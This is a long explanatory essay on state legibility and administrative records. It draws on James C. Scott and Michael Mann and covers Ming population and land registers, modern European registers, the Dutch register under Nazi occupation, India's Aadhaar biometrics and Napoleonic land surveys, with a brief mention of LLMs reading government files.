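# State legibility and AI: what governments can know and control

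## How a record becomes an act of government

State legibility is the degree to which standard records describe people, land and activity in a form that a distant official can read and act on. The term comes from James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, who set it out in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Population registers, land maps, tax rolls, identity numbers and uniform weights and measures make a society more legible. Social scientists use the idea to explain how governments came to tax, conscript, school and police large populations that officials did not know personally.

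Scott wrote mostly about paper records. Governments now keep most of their records in databases, and artificial intelligence (AI) has cut the cost of going through them. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and able to read, classify, summarise and write it, can work through files that ministries never had the staff to open. Whether this gives a government more control over people depends on the steps between a clerk recording something and an official taxing, paying, visiting or arresting somebody.

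### What legibility means

Scott's simplest example is surnames, which he discussed again in 2010 in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online debate on his book hosted by the libertarian Cato Institute. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had only a given name. When neighbours needed more, they added a label for a trade, a place, a father or a bodily trait, and the label usually died with its bearer. In 1427 the city-state of Florence began a survey, the *catasto*, to list the names, ages, homes, land and wealth of everyone it ruled. Apart from a few great families such as the Strozzi, hardly anyone in Tuscany had a family name, so the registrars wrote down strings like "Luigi, son of Paulo, son of Giovanni". A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott uses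 these shares to measure the government's reach, since people needed a fixed name mainly for dealing with officials. He considers the survey a failure, largely because the Tuscans, who had a fair idea of its purpose, dragged their feet.

Luigi's neighbours could easily tell him from the other Luigis. They would also have known which of his fields flooded and whether he paid his debts. Scott calls this practical knowledge, which local people hold and standard records leave out, *métis*, after a Greek word for cunning skill. In English, "local knowledge" will do. A village whose people have plenty of it can still be illegible to a registrar from the capital, who doesn't share it.

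A government can also make a place legible with very little information. From the late 1790s, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which let an assessor estimate a house's size fairly well from outside. Peasants responded by building and rebuilding with as few openings as possible, and officials raised the rate per opening to make up the lost revenue. Scott holds that the health of the rural population suffered for more than a century.

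### When legibility does harm

The subtitle of Scott's book is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. His introduction names four conditions that came together in the worst of these schemes:

- the administrative ordering of nature and society, which covers both the making of simplified records and the rearranging of things to suit them;
- a high-modernist ideology, Scott's name for the confidence that planners with scientific knowledge can redesign a whole society;
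- an authoritarian state that is willing and able to put its full coercive power behind the design;
- a civil society (the associations, parties, churches and newspapers through which people organise outside the state) too weak to resist.

In a later chapter he counts three conditions, because he combines the ordering and the ideology into a single "aspiration", but the argument is the same. The blog post *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes the passage. Legible records give planners the means to act, the ideology makes them want to, and the other two conditions explain why nobody stops them.

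Scott's account of forestry shows how ordering goes beyond listing. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters working for princes who wanted revenue sorted trees into five size classes, calculated the timber in each class, counted the trees on sample plots and drew up tables of future yield. The tables left out the fodder, kindling, medicines and game that villagers took from the same woods. The foresters then replanted the woods to match the tables, with a single species of one age in straight rows. For nearly a century the new forests supplied cheap, steady timber. Once the trees had used up the soil that the old mixed forest had built, yields fell steeply, and storms, blight and pests did far more damage than before.

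All four conditions were present in Tanzania, a case the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) retells in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of Scott's book. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved about five million farmers and their families into new villages, where officials could more easily supply schools and clean water, and also collect taxes. Many of the villages stood on poor soil beside all-weather roads. Farmers now lived too far from their fields to watch the crops, and crowding spread cholera and livestock disease. According to Scott, the government's relative weakness and the peasants' skill at fleeing, smuggling and foot-dragging kept the damage from being worse.

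In Scott's scheme, legibility alone does not produce such a result. In his closing reply in Cato Unbound, he called it a capacity that is good or bad depending on how people use it, and pointed to the French Revolution. The revolutionaries replaced the medieval estates with a standard citizen who had equal rights, which was a great emancipation but also made possible the mass conscription of Napoleon's wars. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* goes further, blaming the damage on authoritarianism and saying the book should mainly be a critique of that. This reading fits Tanzania well enough, but it fits the forests badly, because simplified planting exhausted the soil without anyone having to coerce a population.

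### The critics and the replies

Other readers have complained that Scott undersells what people gain from being on the record. DeLong made the case in Cato Unbound with an example from the year 542, when the emperor Justinian protested that great landlords were hiring away soldiers whom the state had trained and paid, and using them as private enforcers. Anoup, a tenant of one such landlord, Flavius Apion, had lost his cattle and borrowed 15 gold coins. He begged Apion for mercy and called himself a "wretched slave", though he was legally free. The emperor's ignorance of what went on in the countryside left Anoup at his landlord's mercy. Donald Boudreaux, another economist in the debate, pointed to credit. Americans can borrow from strangers because lenders use the Social Security number, which the government issues for its pension system, to look up whether a person repays. Historians make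 a similar point about rights. A review of *Registration and Recognition*, a 2012 volume edited by Keith Breckenridge and Simon Szreter, highlights the book's description of identity registration as an "infrastructure of social rights", and Szreter, at History & Policy, calls such systems a potential source of citizen empowerment.

Scott conceded most of this. He wrote that local practices often include oppression, and he did not defend them across the board. His own essay gives an example of how a standard name can help. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. Someone injured in a crash there needs the ambulance dispatcher to know the road as Route 77. Timothy Lee, a technology policy scholar, offered Scott a stronger defence by separating standards from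 compulsion. Computers joined the internet and took on its standard addresses because their owners wanted to, whereas states forced surnames and property boundaries on people who mostly did not want them. But Lee also noted that voluntary standards tend to be less useful for collecting taxes. A government that meant to protect Anoup would need taxes, and therefore some records that landlords had not volunteered.

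The political scientist Henry Farrell (2008), in *Seeing Like "Seeing Like a State"*, disputes a more basic point, Scott's statement that legibility implies a viewer at the centre who sees what others cannot. He draws on John Brewer's history of the British excise, the tax on goods such as soap, candles and leather. The excise office had sweeping powers, and its inspectors kept soapmakers' vats under lock and key. The leather trade escaped a duty by hiding how it worked until 1697, when a London dealer helped the office design one and lost his business for it. This much fits Scott's account, but opponents of the taxes learned to use statistics from the departments that justified taxes with them. Lobbyists got hold of government figures, first through private contacts and later through Parliament, and the makers of gold and silver wire used statistics on poor relief to argue for repealing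 the duty on their trade. A commenter objected that Scott's real target is the state without a legislature or public sphere to hold it back. Farrell replied that the sentence he was quoting concerns legibility in general, which is a correct reading of the text. The two positions are still close, since the public debate that turned British statistics against the government would be missing under Scott's fourth condition.

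Another objection is that states are not alone in simplifying. Scott agreed, and said that large-scale capitalism reduces local variety as much as any ministry does, except that for capitalists simplification must be profitable. DeLong thinks this difference is decisive and calls the parallel "at best, undemonstrated". He argues that firms depend on local knowledge, from the flick of the wrist that gets a bar code past a supermarket scanner to a pilot's experience of flying a 747, and that a firm that tries to design out such skill loses ground to rivals that respect it. People buy tasteless machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap. The political theorist Jacob Levy added in a letter to Cato Unbound that a high offer for land puts pressure on its owner to sell, but not the kind of pressure the Union Army put on American Indians. Scott answered that few real markets are this competitive,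 because large firms work to turn small, uncertain profits into guaranteed ones through collusion, lobbying and law, which leaves their customers with less choice.

Levy's distinction seems right when somebody applies force. It matters much less for records, which pass back and forth between governments and businesses. Boudreaux's Social Security number began as a government identifier, and lenders adopted it as theirs. A government can also use the records of banks and employers.

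The most serious objection to using Scott as evidence is that he chose cases that failed. DeLong asks why the book opens with ruined German forests rather than with England, where systematic experiment had produced a sophisticated and sustainable agriculture. The political scientist David Laitin objected in a 1999 review that an author free to pick from all of history will always find cases that agree with him. Scott also leaves rival explanations untested. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in 2001 that Soviet collective farms failed because farmers had no incentive to work, which has little to do with lost local knowledge. Scott limits his subtitle to "certain schemes", and a few well-studied disasters are enough to show how harm comes about. But they cannot show how often ordering a society leads to harm, or how many registers and surveys worked as intended.

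Whether a state project has failed depends on whose purpose it is judged by. DeLong reports Scott's observation that Soviet collective farms were bad at producing food but worked well as a way for the state to fix wages, take a large share of the grain and break the countryside politically.

### Infrastructural power and control

Scott's theory deals more with how officials come to know a society than with how they get their decisions carried out in it. The sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) is a better guide to the second, and distinguishes two senses in which a state can be strong. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's illustration is a despot he calls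 the Red Queen, who can have anybody's head off, "provided the person is at hand", but has difficulty getting at subjects who are out of sight.

The two powers vary independently. Medieval European kingdoms had little of either. Roman emperors had great despotic power but weak control over daily life in the provinces. Modern capitalist democracies have little despotic power and a lot of infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot seize an opponent's property on a whim, but their tax offices can assess almost anyone's income at source, which according to Mann no state before about 1850 could do. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union ranked high on both, though he thinks they probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for their despotism, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He also warns that infrastructural power tends to bring more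 despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, even in democracies.

Mann traces the growth of infrastructural power to a centrally coordinated division of labour among the state's activities, literacy, coinage with uniform weights and measures, and faster communication and transport. Some of these developments make society more legible to the state. A register or a standard measure helps an official find out what somebody owes, but collecting it takes roads, telegraphs and staff. Mann distinguishes information from enforcement when he describes the modern state, which can immediately recall a mass of information about its citizens and can also enforce its will almost anywhere within the day.

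Justinian's case shows that a ruler can know about a problem in detail and still be unable to act on it. He knew enough about the missing soldiers to threaten landlords with confiscation and the soldiers with death, although DeLong describes the countryside as illegible to him. But Flavius Apion, whose thugs beat the tenants, was also the prefect who headed the imperial bureaucracy, and better records would not have made him willing to act against himself.

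Control is a further step. A state has control when people act as its decision intended. Nyerere's officials had the infrastructural power to move millions of farmers, but they could not make crops grow beside the road. French assessors collected the window tax, but the tax also led people to live in darker houses, which the assessors never intended.

### The six stages and the bottleneck

A headman who sees his neighbour hide a cow from the tax collector can act on what he saw, but an official three hundred miles away needs paperwork. For that official, getting from a fact to an act of government takes six stages, each of which uses the output of the one before it.

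| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Example from a tax office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A fact about a person, place or activity | An entry in a standard form | An employer writes down a worker's wages |
| Report | An entry in the place where somebody made it | The entry, or a total, in an office with power to decide | The employer sends the figure to the tax office |
| Join | Entries in separate files | One file for each person or parcel of land | A clerk matches the wages with a bank's report of interest |
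| Read | The joined file | A finding about what the file means | The worker earned more than the tax return declares |
| Select | Findings about many people | A list of cases to pursue | The office picks out the likely evaders |
| Act | A case on the list | A bill, payment, visit, arrest or refusal | An inspector demands the missing tax |

Governments have failed at each of these stages. In 1427, Florence got stuck at the first because Tuscans stalled over what to declare. The people who supply reports may have reasons to distort them. Joining records fails when a name does not identify a single person. Scott gives an example from the film *Witness*: a detective looking for an Amish boy has a surname and a telephone directory, but many Amish families share the surname and none has a telephone, so he makes no progress until the boy's mother helps him. Reading took ingenuity when an assessor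 had to infer a house from its windows. LLMs may let officials work without standard categories at this stage, though Farrell's *High Modernism made our world* (2024) leaves open whether this will ease or worsen the problems Scott described. Selecting fails when the wrong people end up on the list, and acting fails when nobody carries out the order, as happened with Justinian.

The stages also feed back into one another. A tax demand creates a fresh record, and it teaches people what to hide next time.

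Because each stage depends on the ones before it, the stage with the least capacity, called the bottleneck, limits the output of the whole process, and improving any other stage changes little. Suppose a country has 10,000 tax evaders. Its records cover 90% of them, or 9,000 people. Clerks correctly join the files of 90% of these, or 8,100. Selection picks out 80% of those, which gives a list of 6,480 names, but the staff can pursue only 1,000 cases a year. This example assumes that reporting and reading lose nobody and that every name on the list is an evader. In practice the list would also include some honest taxpayers, who would take up inspectors' time.

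Now the office buys a better selection system, which finds 99% of the evaders in the joined files instead of 80%. The list grows by 1,539 names to 8,019, but the staff still pursue only 1,000, so the purchase leads to no additional visits. Even a system that found only about 12% of the evaders would have given the inspectors a full year's work.

The same arithmetic leads to the opposite conclusion for a state like fifteenth-century Florence. If its records cover only 500 of the 10,000 evaders, joining and selection at the original rates leave 360 names, and most of the inspectors' time goes unused. Hiring more inspectors would achieve nothing, but better records would help until they covered about 1,390 evaders. The list would then reach 1,000 names, which is as many as the inspectors can handle.

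Better selection can raise more money even when the number of cases stays the same. An office with 8,019 names can choose the thousand who owe the most, and may collect far more than it would by visiting a thousand people on a shorter list in no particular order. The number of cases rises only when each one takes less work, for instance when the office can deduct the missing tax from a refund instead of sending someone to visit. If its staff could settle 10,000 cases a year this way, the improvement in selection, which had added no cases before, would add all 1,539.

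## Population registers and what keeps them true

The imaginary tax office missed its first thousand evaders before any clerk had matched or selected anything, because its records covered only 90% of them. Coverage of people, as opposed to land or income, depends on the population register, a continuously updated list of a territory's residents. A census counts residents on one date and is expected to become outdated, but a register has to stay correct, so somebody has to update it whenever a person is born, moves or dies.

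### How a register is built, and how it decays

Denmark's Central Person Register, which dates from 1968, is a typical population register. It holds each person's legal name, address and family ties, along with a unique ten-digit number. Six digits give the date of birth, and the other four distinguish people born on the same day. An official who has the number can find the right person even after a marriage, a move or a spelling mistake. The registrars of Florence could not do this with a name like "Luigi, son of Paulo".

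The number's design also helps catch copying errors. Originally, a clerk could multiply the ten digits by 4, 3, 2, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, add up the results and check that the total was divisible by 11. Mistyping one digit or swapping two different neighbouring digits always makes the total fail this test. Since 2007 Denmark has issued some numbers that fail it, because it was running out of numbers that pass for certain birth dates.

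No such test can show whether the person still lives at the address. Danes must report a move within five days, and a register stays accurate only as long as people do this. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 where a tenth of the residents move each year and one mover in twenty fails to report it, 500 addresses would become wrong in the first year. But some people with wrong addresses would also move again each year, and most of them would report the new address, which corrects the entry. The number of wrong addresses would level off at 5,000, when as many are corrected each year as become wrong.

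When people leave the country without telling the town hall, they have no next move to report that would correct the register. If 1,000 people emigrate each year and one in twenty does not report it, the register wrongly lists 50 more people each year, and these errors accumulate until someone looks for them. Unreported deaths accumulate in the same way.

### The Yellow Registers

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, gathered enormous amounts of population data and still lost track of its people. *明清户籍制度的演变与其所造文书* (Luan Chengxian, 2010), a history of household registration under the Ming and Qing dynasties, reproduces the edict of 1370 that headed every household's certificate. In it, the founding emperor announced that the army had finished its campaigns and would now go from county to county comparing certificates with the government's copies. People whose papers matched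 were good subjects, and anyone whose papers did not match would be drafted. Officials who hid people would be beheaded. One surviving certificate lists the five members of Wang Jifo's household in Qimen county: Wang, aged 36, his elder brother, their wives and a boy of four. They owned a tiled house of three rooms and no land.

In 1381 the government replaced the certificates with the Yellow Registers, named after the covers of the copies sent to the capital. Every ten years each household filled in a four-part form listing what it had at the previous compilation, what it had gained, what it had lost and what it had now. Village headmen collected the forms, and the county office compared them with the previous set. The government also used the registers to sort households into groups of 110 and fix in advance the year each would owe labour service to the state.

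An entry could record changes in a family in detail. In 1412 Li Jingxiang's household, also in Qimen, reported that an elder brother and a stepfather had died and that it had sold almost 38 *mu* of land (about two and a half hectares) to two named buyers. It now consisted of two-year-old Jingxiang, who was its legal head, a mother aged 39, and two girls aged seven and five.

County clerks did check such claims. Yi Ruolan's study of how the Ming registered women, *明代賦役改革前的婦女與戶籍簿冊登記* (2024), includes a 1562 form on which Wang Yin, aged 55, listed himself as unfit for service because of an eye disease. The county struck this out and moved him to the column of able-bodied men. The form also records that his nephew had married a twenty-year-old woman whose own family had never reported her, so she entered the register only through her marriage. Yi notes that families hid women to escape a salt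 levy, which officials assessed by the number of mouths.

The Ming dynasty compiled its population registers 27 times between 1381 and 1642. It kept the central copies on islands in a lake near Nanjing, and each round added about 60,000 volumes. Shortly before the dynasty fell, the archive held about 1.7 million documents in 700 buildings.

By then many of the entries were false. Early in the dynasty the state took much of its revenue as labour, so it needed to know who was fit to work, and it punished hiding severely. Over the sixteenth century it turned labour duties into payments in silver and assessed more and more of them on land. According to a local history of Haiyan, near the coast south of the Yangtze, compiled in the 1620s and quoted by Luan, real household registers survived north of the river, where officials still assigned service by counting men. South of the river, where they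 assigned it by land, landowners had invented most of the listed people to split their holdings under false names, while newborn children were never registered.

Tax liability therefore gives households a reason to hide people and officials a reason to find them. The southern registers got worse when officials lost that reason, even though households also had less reason to hide people. Once a county could collect its silver by taxing land, a clerk gained nothing by going round to count people, and copying the previous register was easier for everyone. Luan found that some registers repeated old ones. Girls disappeared from most registers, and when the official Ye Chunji asked why, the clerks told him that nobody had ever entered girls. In 1626 the empire's official population was 51,655,459 and a half, and according to Luan the half can only be half a tax unit.

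The people who kept the registers had interests too. *明清时期徽州的里书更换与私册流转* (Huang Zhongxin, 2015) uses contracts from Huizhou, the prefecture that included Qimen, to trace the village scribes who held the tax registers. One large lineage often monopolised the post, or several small ones took turns. A county magistrate who wanted to check an entry would have been relying on a scribe for information about the scribe's own relatives.

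A famous story about the Yellow Registers appears in *《中国人口三千年》摘抄*, an anonymous reader's excerpts from a popular history of China's population. In it, the Qing official Zhu Kejian, arguing for an end to the registers, reports that in 1642 somebody had already drawn up those for the twenty-fourth year of the Chongzhen reign. That year would have been 1651, seven years after the last Ming emperor died. The evidence is thin, and the date is odd because the next compilation was not due until 1652. The surviving registers are good enough evidence of copying without this story.

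### What happened when the tax unit went

The Qing at first kept the system and made it worse. Officials counted *ding*, a term that had originally meant able-bodied men but had come to mean shares of a tax bill. Some counties calculated *ding* from land and others from grain, so totals included decimal fractions. In 1734 the empire reported 27.4 million *ding*.

Two decisions then separated counting from taxing. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor froze the head tax, so that newly added men would owe nothing extra. From 1741 the government took its population figures from the *baojia* registers, which existed to help neighbourhoods police themselves. The total for that year was 143.4 million, more than five times the figure seven years earlier.

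A *baojia* register of 1701 from Xiuning county, also in Huizhou, shows what the policing lists recorded. Pan Xi, a farmer of 66, appears with his son, three unnamed women and a lodger, a twenty-year-old who made tofu. The entry for Shao Qiwen, a fortune-teller, includes a brother working in Beijing. Local officers looking for bandits cared about lodgers and absent brothers, whom tax clerks had reason to ignore. Luan considers the new figures close to the truth, though the forms still reflected the old purpose by recording women only as a number.

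Deng's *Fact or Fiction?* (2003) defends China's official population counts against historians who replace them with smooth curves of their own. He counts 104 official censuses between AD 2 and 1911. He argues that officials who could survey irregular fields and grade their soil could certainly count people, which is easier. Mistakes, in his view, must have come from the villages, and since the historian Ho Ping-ti found the village figures fairly accurate, the totals must be too.

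Deng is right that a curve drawn by hand is no improvement on a flawed record, and he concedes that the figures from about 1650 to 1750 do not add up. His argument about skill is weaker, because clerks can correctly total false entries. The old saying that there are runaway men under heaven, but no runaway land, also gives one reason why counting people is harder than measuring fields.

### Running away from the register

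When a household fled, Ming law required the local office to trace it, demand its return, punish it and put it back to work. Earlier dynasties had sent inspectors to catch people who stayed at home and lied about themselves. In the late sixth century, according to the same excerpts, Emperor Wen of the Sui dynasty ordered officials to compare people's faces with their registered ages, because men between 18 and 60 owed service and many claimed to be younger or older. The officials also invited neighbours to inform on each other. They added about 440,000 men of working age to the registers, and 1.64 million people in all.

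In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott wrote about people who fled valley states for the uplands of mainland South-east Asia and the neighbouring provinces of China and India. Some scholars call this area of about 2.5 million square kilometres Zomia. He argued that the hill peoples were largely descended from people who had escaped taxes, conscription and forced labour in the valleys, and that their farming, social organisation and even lack of writing kept officials away. Critics replied that hill people also came down to trade, raid and settle, and that some highland peoples built cities and states of their own. The same family could flee the valleys in one generation and return in another, weighing what the state demanded against what it offered. For long periods, registration brought demands and few benefits.

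### Registers that people want to be on

Britain set up two population registers within 25 years, and only the second gave people a reason to keep their entries current. In 1915 the government listed everyone between 15 and 65, chiefly to find men for the army and munitions work. People had no reason to report a change of address, and the register was soon out of date. According to Jon Agar's *Identity Cards in Britain* (2005), Sylvanus Vivian, the Registrar General who planned the next register, concluded that it would last only if it was tied to another scheme that people needed in daily life. On 29 September 1939, four weeks into the Second World War, enumerators visited every household and listed around 40 million people. Food rationing began in January, and nobody could get a ration book without an identity card. A family that moved had to update its entry before it could buy butter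 from a new grocer.

In 1939 the government named three uses for the register, but by 1950 thirty-nine agencies were using it. That December a policeman stopped a motorist, Clarence Willcock, who refused to show his identity card. The judges who heard his appeal upheld the conviction but criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in 1952. The register continued as the basis of the National Health Service's list of patients, which people also wanted to be on.

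A register tied to rations or pensions will tend to keep people who have died, because their households have a reason to go on claiming for them, while one tied to taxes or conscription will tend to miss people, such as the grown sons Ming households had a reason not to mention. The Nordic countries use the same number for taxes and benefits. Swedish priests had to keep lists of their parishioners from 1686, and since 1947 each resident has had a personal number, which Swedes now use to see a doctor, receive wages and pay tax. A person who hid from the tax agency would also lose access to healthcare and wages. Denmark trusted its registers enough to produce its 1981 census from them without sending out any forms.

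Szreter's *The Right of Registration* (2007) argues that registration can be a source of rights, and even treats it as a human right. His main case is England, where parishes recorded baptisms, marriages and burials from 1538. Under the Poor Laws, a parish owed relief to its own poor, so an entry in the register could help a destitute person prove which parish they belonged to. Yi finds a trace of the same thing in the Ming registers. Recording a woman's name and age let the state control her, but it also recognised her as a person, and courts could later rely on the entry.

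Even the Nordic registers lose track of some people who leave. *Over-coverage in population registers leads to bias in demographic estimates* (2020), by Andrea Monti and colleagues, examines this problem in Sweden. Immigrants who leave without deregistering still count as residents, but the register misses their later deaths and births, so immigrants' mortality and fertility rates look lower than they are. Correcting for this changed both rates substantially at the ages when people migrate most.

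### Measuring how true a register is

A government can check its register by knocking on doors. Germany has no central population register, and each municipality keeps its own. For the census of 15 May 2022, the statistical offices combined the municipal files and sent interviewers to a sample of addresses covering about 10 million people. The interviewers looked for residents missing from the register and for entries for people who did not live at the address, which Germans call *Karteileichen* ("card-index corpses"). The offices then used the results to correct the population totals.

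Germany's 2022 census counted 82.7 million people, about 1.4 million fewer than the official running figure, which updates the previous census with registered births, deaths and moves. The running figure was therefore off by less than 2% after eleven years. Foreign nationals accounted for nearly a million of the difference, although they make up only about an eighth of the population. Many had presumably left the country without deregistering. The 2011 census had also come in below the running figure, by 1.5 million. Because German cities receive money according to their number of residents, Berlin and Hamburg challenged that count in the Constitutional Court, but they lost in 2018.

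Most countries have never run such a check, so in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), the political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang used a measure that doesn't require one. It is based on age heaping, the tendency of people who are unsure of their age to round it to a number like 30 or 45. In an accurate count, about a fifth of people between 23 and 62 have an age ending in 0 or 5. One standard measure, the Whipple index, divides the number of people who report such an age by the number expected and multiplies by 100. If 3,000 out of 10,000 people give an age ending in 0 or 5, the index is 3,000 ÷ 2,000 × 100, or 150. Lee and Zhang used the Myers index, which covers all ten final digits. It adds up how far each digit's share is from 10% and halves the total, which gives the minimum share of people who must have reported a wrong final digit.

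They reason that people know their exact age when schools, clinics and registrars have kept asking for it, and that officials who have birth records can correct a wrong one. They found that states with less heaping tend to collect more tax. The measure is inexpensive and can be applied far back in time, but economic historians use the same heaping to measure numeracy. A population that can count is also likely to be richer and easier to tax, so the link to taxation does not prove that legibility produced the revenue. The index also misses some forgeries, which would have mattered to the Ming. If a clerk copies an old register and adds ten years to everybody's age, every final digit stays the same and the forgery scores exactly as well as the original.

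### The Dutch register under occupation

The Netherlands had one of the most accurate population registers in Europe when Germany invaded in May 1940. Each municipality kept a card for every resident, which stated their religion and followed them when they moved. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant in charge of the inspectorate, had devised an identity card that was extremely hard to forge. The Dutch government had rejected compulsory cards before the war, but the occupiers adopted his design. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to report to the authorities. About 160,000 people did so, and few dared to stay away when officials could check the register. Amsterdam's statisticians drew a map for the occupiers with one dot for every ten Jews.

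The Germans and their helpers murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands and about a quarter of those in France. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson argue in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) that the Dutch register played a significant part in the difference. France had not asked about religion in its census since 1872, and it had no national register of residents until an official named René Carmille built one on punched cards for the Vichy government. Carmille held back the information that would have identified Jews. He died in Dachau in 1945.

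But missing data cannot account for the whole gap. From October 1940 the Paris police built their own card index of Jews, who registered because the law required it. For the round-up of 16 and 17 July 1942 the police pulled about 27,000 cards and arrested about 13,000 people. The list was good, but the arrests fell short because warnings had leaked, people had hidden, and some policemen had not looked very hard. France was also larger, part of it stayed free of German troops until November 1942, and the Vichy government became less willing to help as the war turned. In the Netherlands a German civilian administration close to the SS was in charge. Survival there still varied widely between provinces, although their registers were much the same.

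The Dutch register left people with fewer ways of avoiding the deportations, though it did not cause them. The resistance understood this, and in March 1943, eight months after the deportation trains began leaving, a group dressed as policemen set fire to the Amsterdam registry and destroyed around 15% of its cards.

### What biometrics change

Sui inspectors could judge whether a man looked 60, but not whether he had already registered in the next county under another name. Software can now search for such duplicates by comparing a person's fingerprints, irises and face with those of everyone already registered, a process called de-duplication. The largest example is Aadhaar, India's identity system, which since 2010 has given residents a twelve-digit number after scanning all ten fingerprints, both irises and the face and checking for duplicates.

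Each comparison has a tiny chance of matching two different people, and the number of comparisons grows with the database. When the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, had enrolled 84 million people, its software wrongly flagged 0.057% of new applicants as duplicates, according to its report *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* (2012). If false matches grow in proportion to the database, the rate at 1.2 billion people would be about fourteen times as high, at 0.8%, or one applicant in 123. The average over the whole enrolment would be half that, so staff would have to review nearly five million wrongly flagged applicants by hand. The mathematician Hans Varghese Mathews reached a similar figure, one in 121, in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (2016). The authority rejected his extrapolation.

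Better algorithms reduce the number of missed matches. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best face recognition software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches through 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% in 2014. Even so, India's state auditor found in 2022 that the authority issuing Aadhaar numbers had had to cancel more than 475,000 of them as duplicates, a tiny share of the total.

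Preventing double enrolment helps most where it is the main way of cheating. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested this in the Indian state of Jharkhand (*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, 2020). Under India's largest welfare programme, households with a ration card buy subsidised grain from licensed shops. The state was about to require customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint matched against Aadhaar. The researchers had it introduce the rule in random order across 132 sub-districts with 15 million beneficiaries, so that they could compare early and late areas fairly. They measured leakage as the difference between the grain the government sent to the shops and the grain households told surveyors they had received.

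The fingerprint check by itself did not reduce leakage, probably because shopkeepers were mostly cheating real customers. A shopkeeper who hands over four kilos and records five does not need an invented cardholder, and a fingerprint scan only confirms that the customer is genuine. The check also made shopping slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand lost 10% of their benefits.

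Leakage fell sharply later, when the state began to use the new data to act against the shops. The electronic records showed how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and officials deducted that amount from the next delivery. Dealers had already sold much of that grain. Households received less because dealers passed part of the cut on to them, so the state recovered public money partly at their expense.

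Being removed from government records can cause serious harm. In September 2017 Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand's Simdega district, died after her family had gone without rations because officials had cancelled their ration card, which was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she had starved, while the state government blamed malaria.

Aadhaar has now issued about 1.4 billion numbers, and its hardest remaining problem is an old one for population registers, finding out who has died. De-duplication stops one person from having two numbers, but it doesn't detect deaths. In November 2025 the authority that runs Aadhaar announced that it had deactivated more than 20 million dead people's numbers, which it found by matching its database with death registrations and welfare files. India registers at least eight million deaths a year, and Aadhaar passed a billion numbers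 in 2016, so most dead people's numbers are probably still active. Face matching partly solves this, because pensioners can now prove they are alive by looking into a phone, and their pension stops if they don't. If a dead person was drawing no benefit, the authority still depends on a relative or an official to report the death.

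## Land maps and property tax

Ming officials came to tax land more than people, partly because it was easier to keep track of than people, who could die, emigrate or enrol twice under different names. To tax land they needed a cadastre, an official record, usually with a map, of each parcel's boundaries, owner and taxable value. A cadastre still goes out of date, much as a population register does, because owners, buildings and prices change.

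### The steps of a survey

A surveyor can find the area of a four-sided field by measuring one diagonal and the distance from it to each of the other two corners. The diagonal divides the field into two triangles, so if it is 120 metres long and the corners are 40 and 30 metres from it, the area is ½ × 120 × (40 + 30) = 4,200 square metres, or 0.42 hectares. The surveyor numbers the parcel on the map, and a clerk records an owner's name against the number, usually after asking the people present. Assessors then classify the field by its use and soil. If land of that class yields 50 francs per hectare a year, the field's assessed income is 21 francs, and at a tax rate of one fifth the owner owes 4.20 francs.

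In terms of the six stages, everything up to the classing of the soil is recording, the valuation is reading and the bill is the act. The survey must also be kept up to date. When the owner sells half the field, somebody has to draw a new line, number the two halves and enter the buyer's name, or the next bill for the whole field will go to the seller.

### The Fish-Scale Registers

Chinese officials were making maps of this sort by the twelfth century. They called them Fish-Scale Registers, because the plots on a village map looked like the scales on a fish. The first Ming emperor sent students from the Imperial University to update the maps of western Zhejiang in 1368, and ordered a survey of the whole empire in 1387. Each village's set had a single map of all the plots and a drawing of each one, with its owner, measurements and type of land.

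The single map made cheating difficult, because a field drawn too small left a gap between it and its neighbours. Owners also had a reason to want their plots on the map, because officials used these registers to issue certificates of ownership, which carried weight in land disputes. Officials calculated tax from the total that each household declared in the Yellow Registers, not directly from the maps, since one person could own land in several places. Government surveyors, by contrast, made the maps in the field.

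The Ming therefore had a good map of the land but a poor list of taxpayers. To check a household's declared total, a clerk would have had to find its plots in every village where it owned land, using only names.

The maps deteriorated too. In December 1580 Zhang Juzheng, the head of the government, launched a new survey after testing its procedures. He paid the surveyors in advance, made them sign their sheets and punished false entries severely. Zhang died before officials could combine the results for the whole empire, but counties used the new maps, and later Ming and Qing land records built on them.

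### Napoleon's survey

Revolutionary France introduced a single land tax in 1790 without a survey to base it on, and landowners in many places complained that they were paying other people's share. The government first tried mapping blocks of land under the same crop, but those maps did not show who owned what. In 1807 Napoleon ordered a survey of every parcel. He wanted a fairer tax, and he told his treasury minister that a good parcel survey would complete his civil code by fixing property boundaries and preventing lawsuits.

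In each commune, or municipality, surveyors mapped and numbered the parcels, and a panel of local landowners sorted each kind of land into a few classes of quality. The government decided how much the tax should raise and divided the sum among regions and then communes. From 1821 officials used the valuations only to split each commune's share among its owners. Anyone who got his field into too low a class raised his neighbours' bills, so they had a reason to object.

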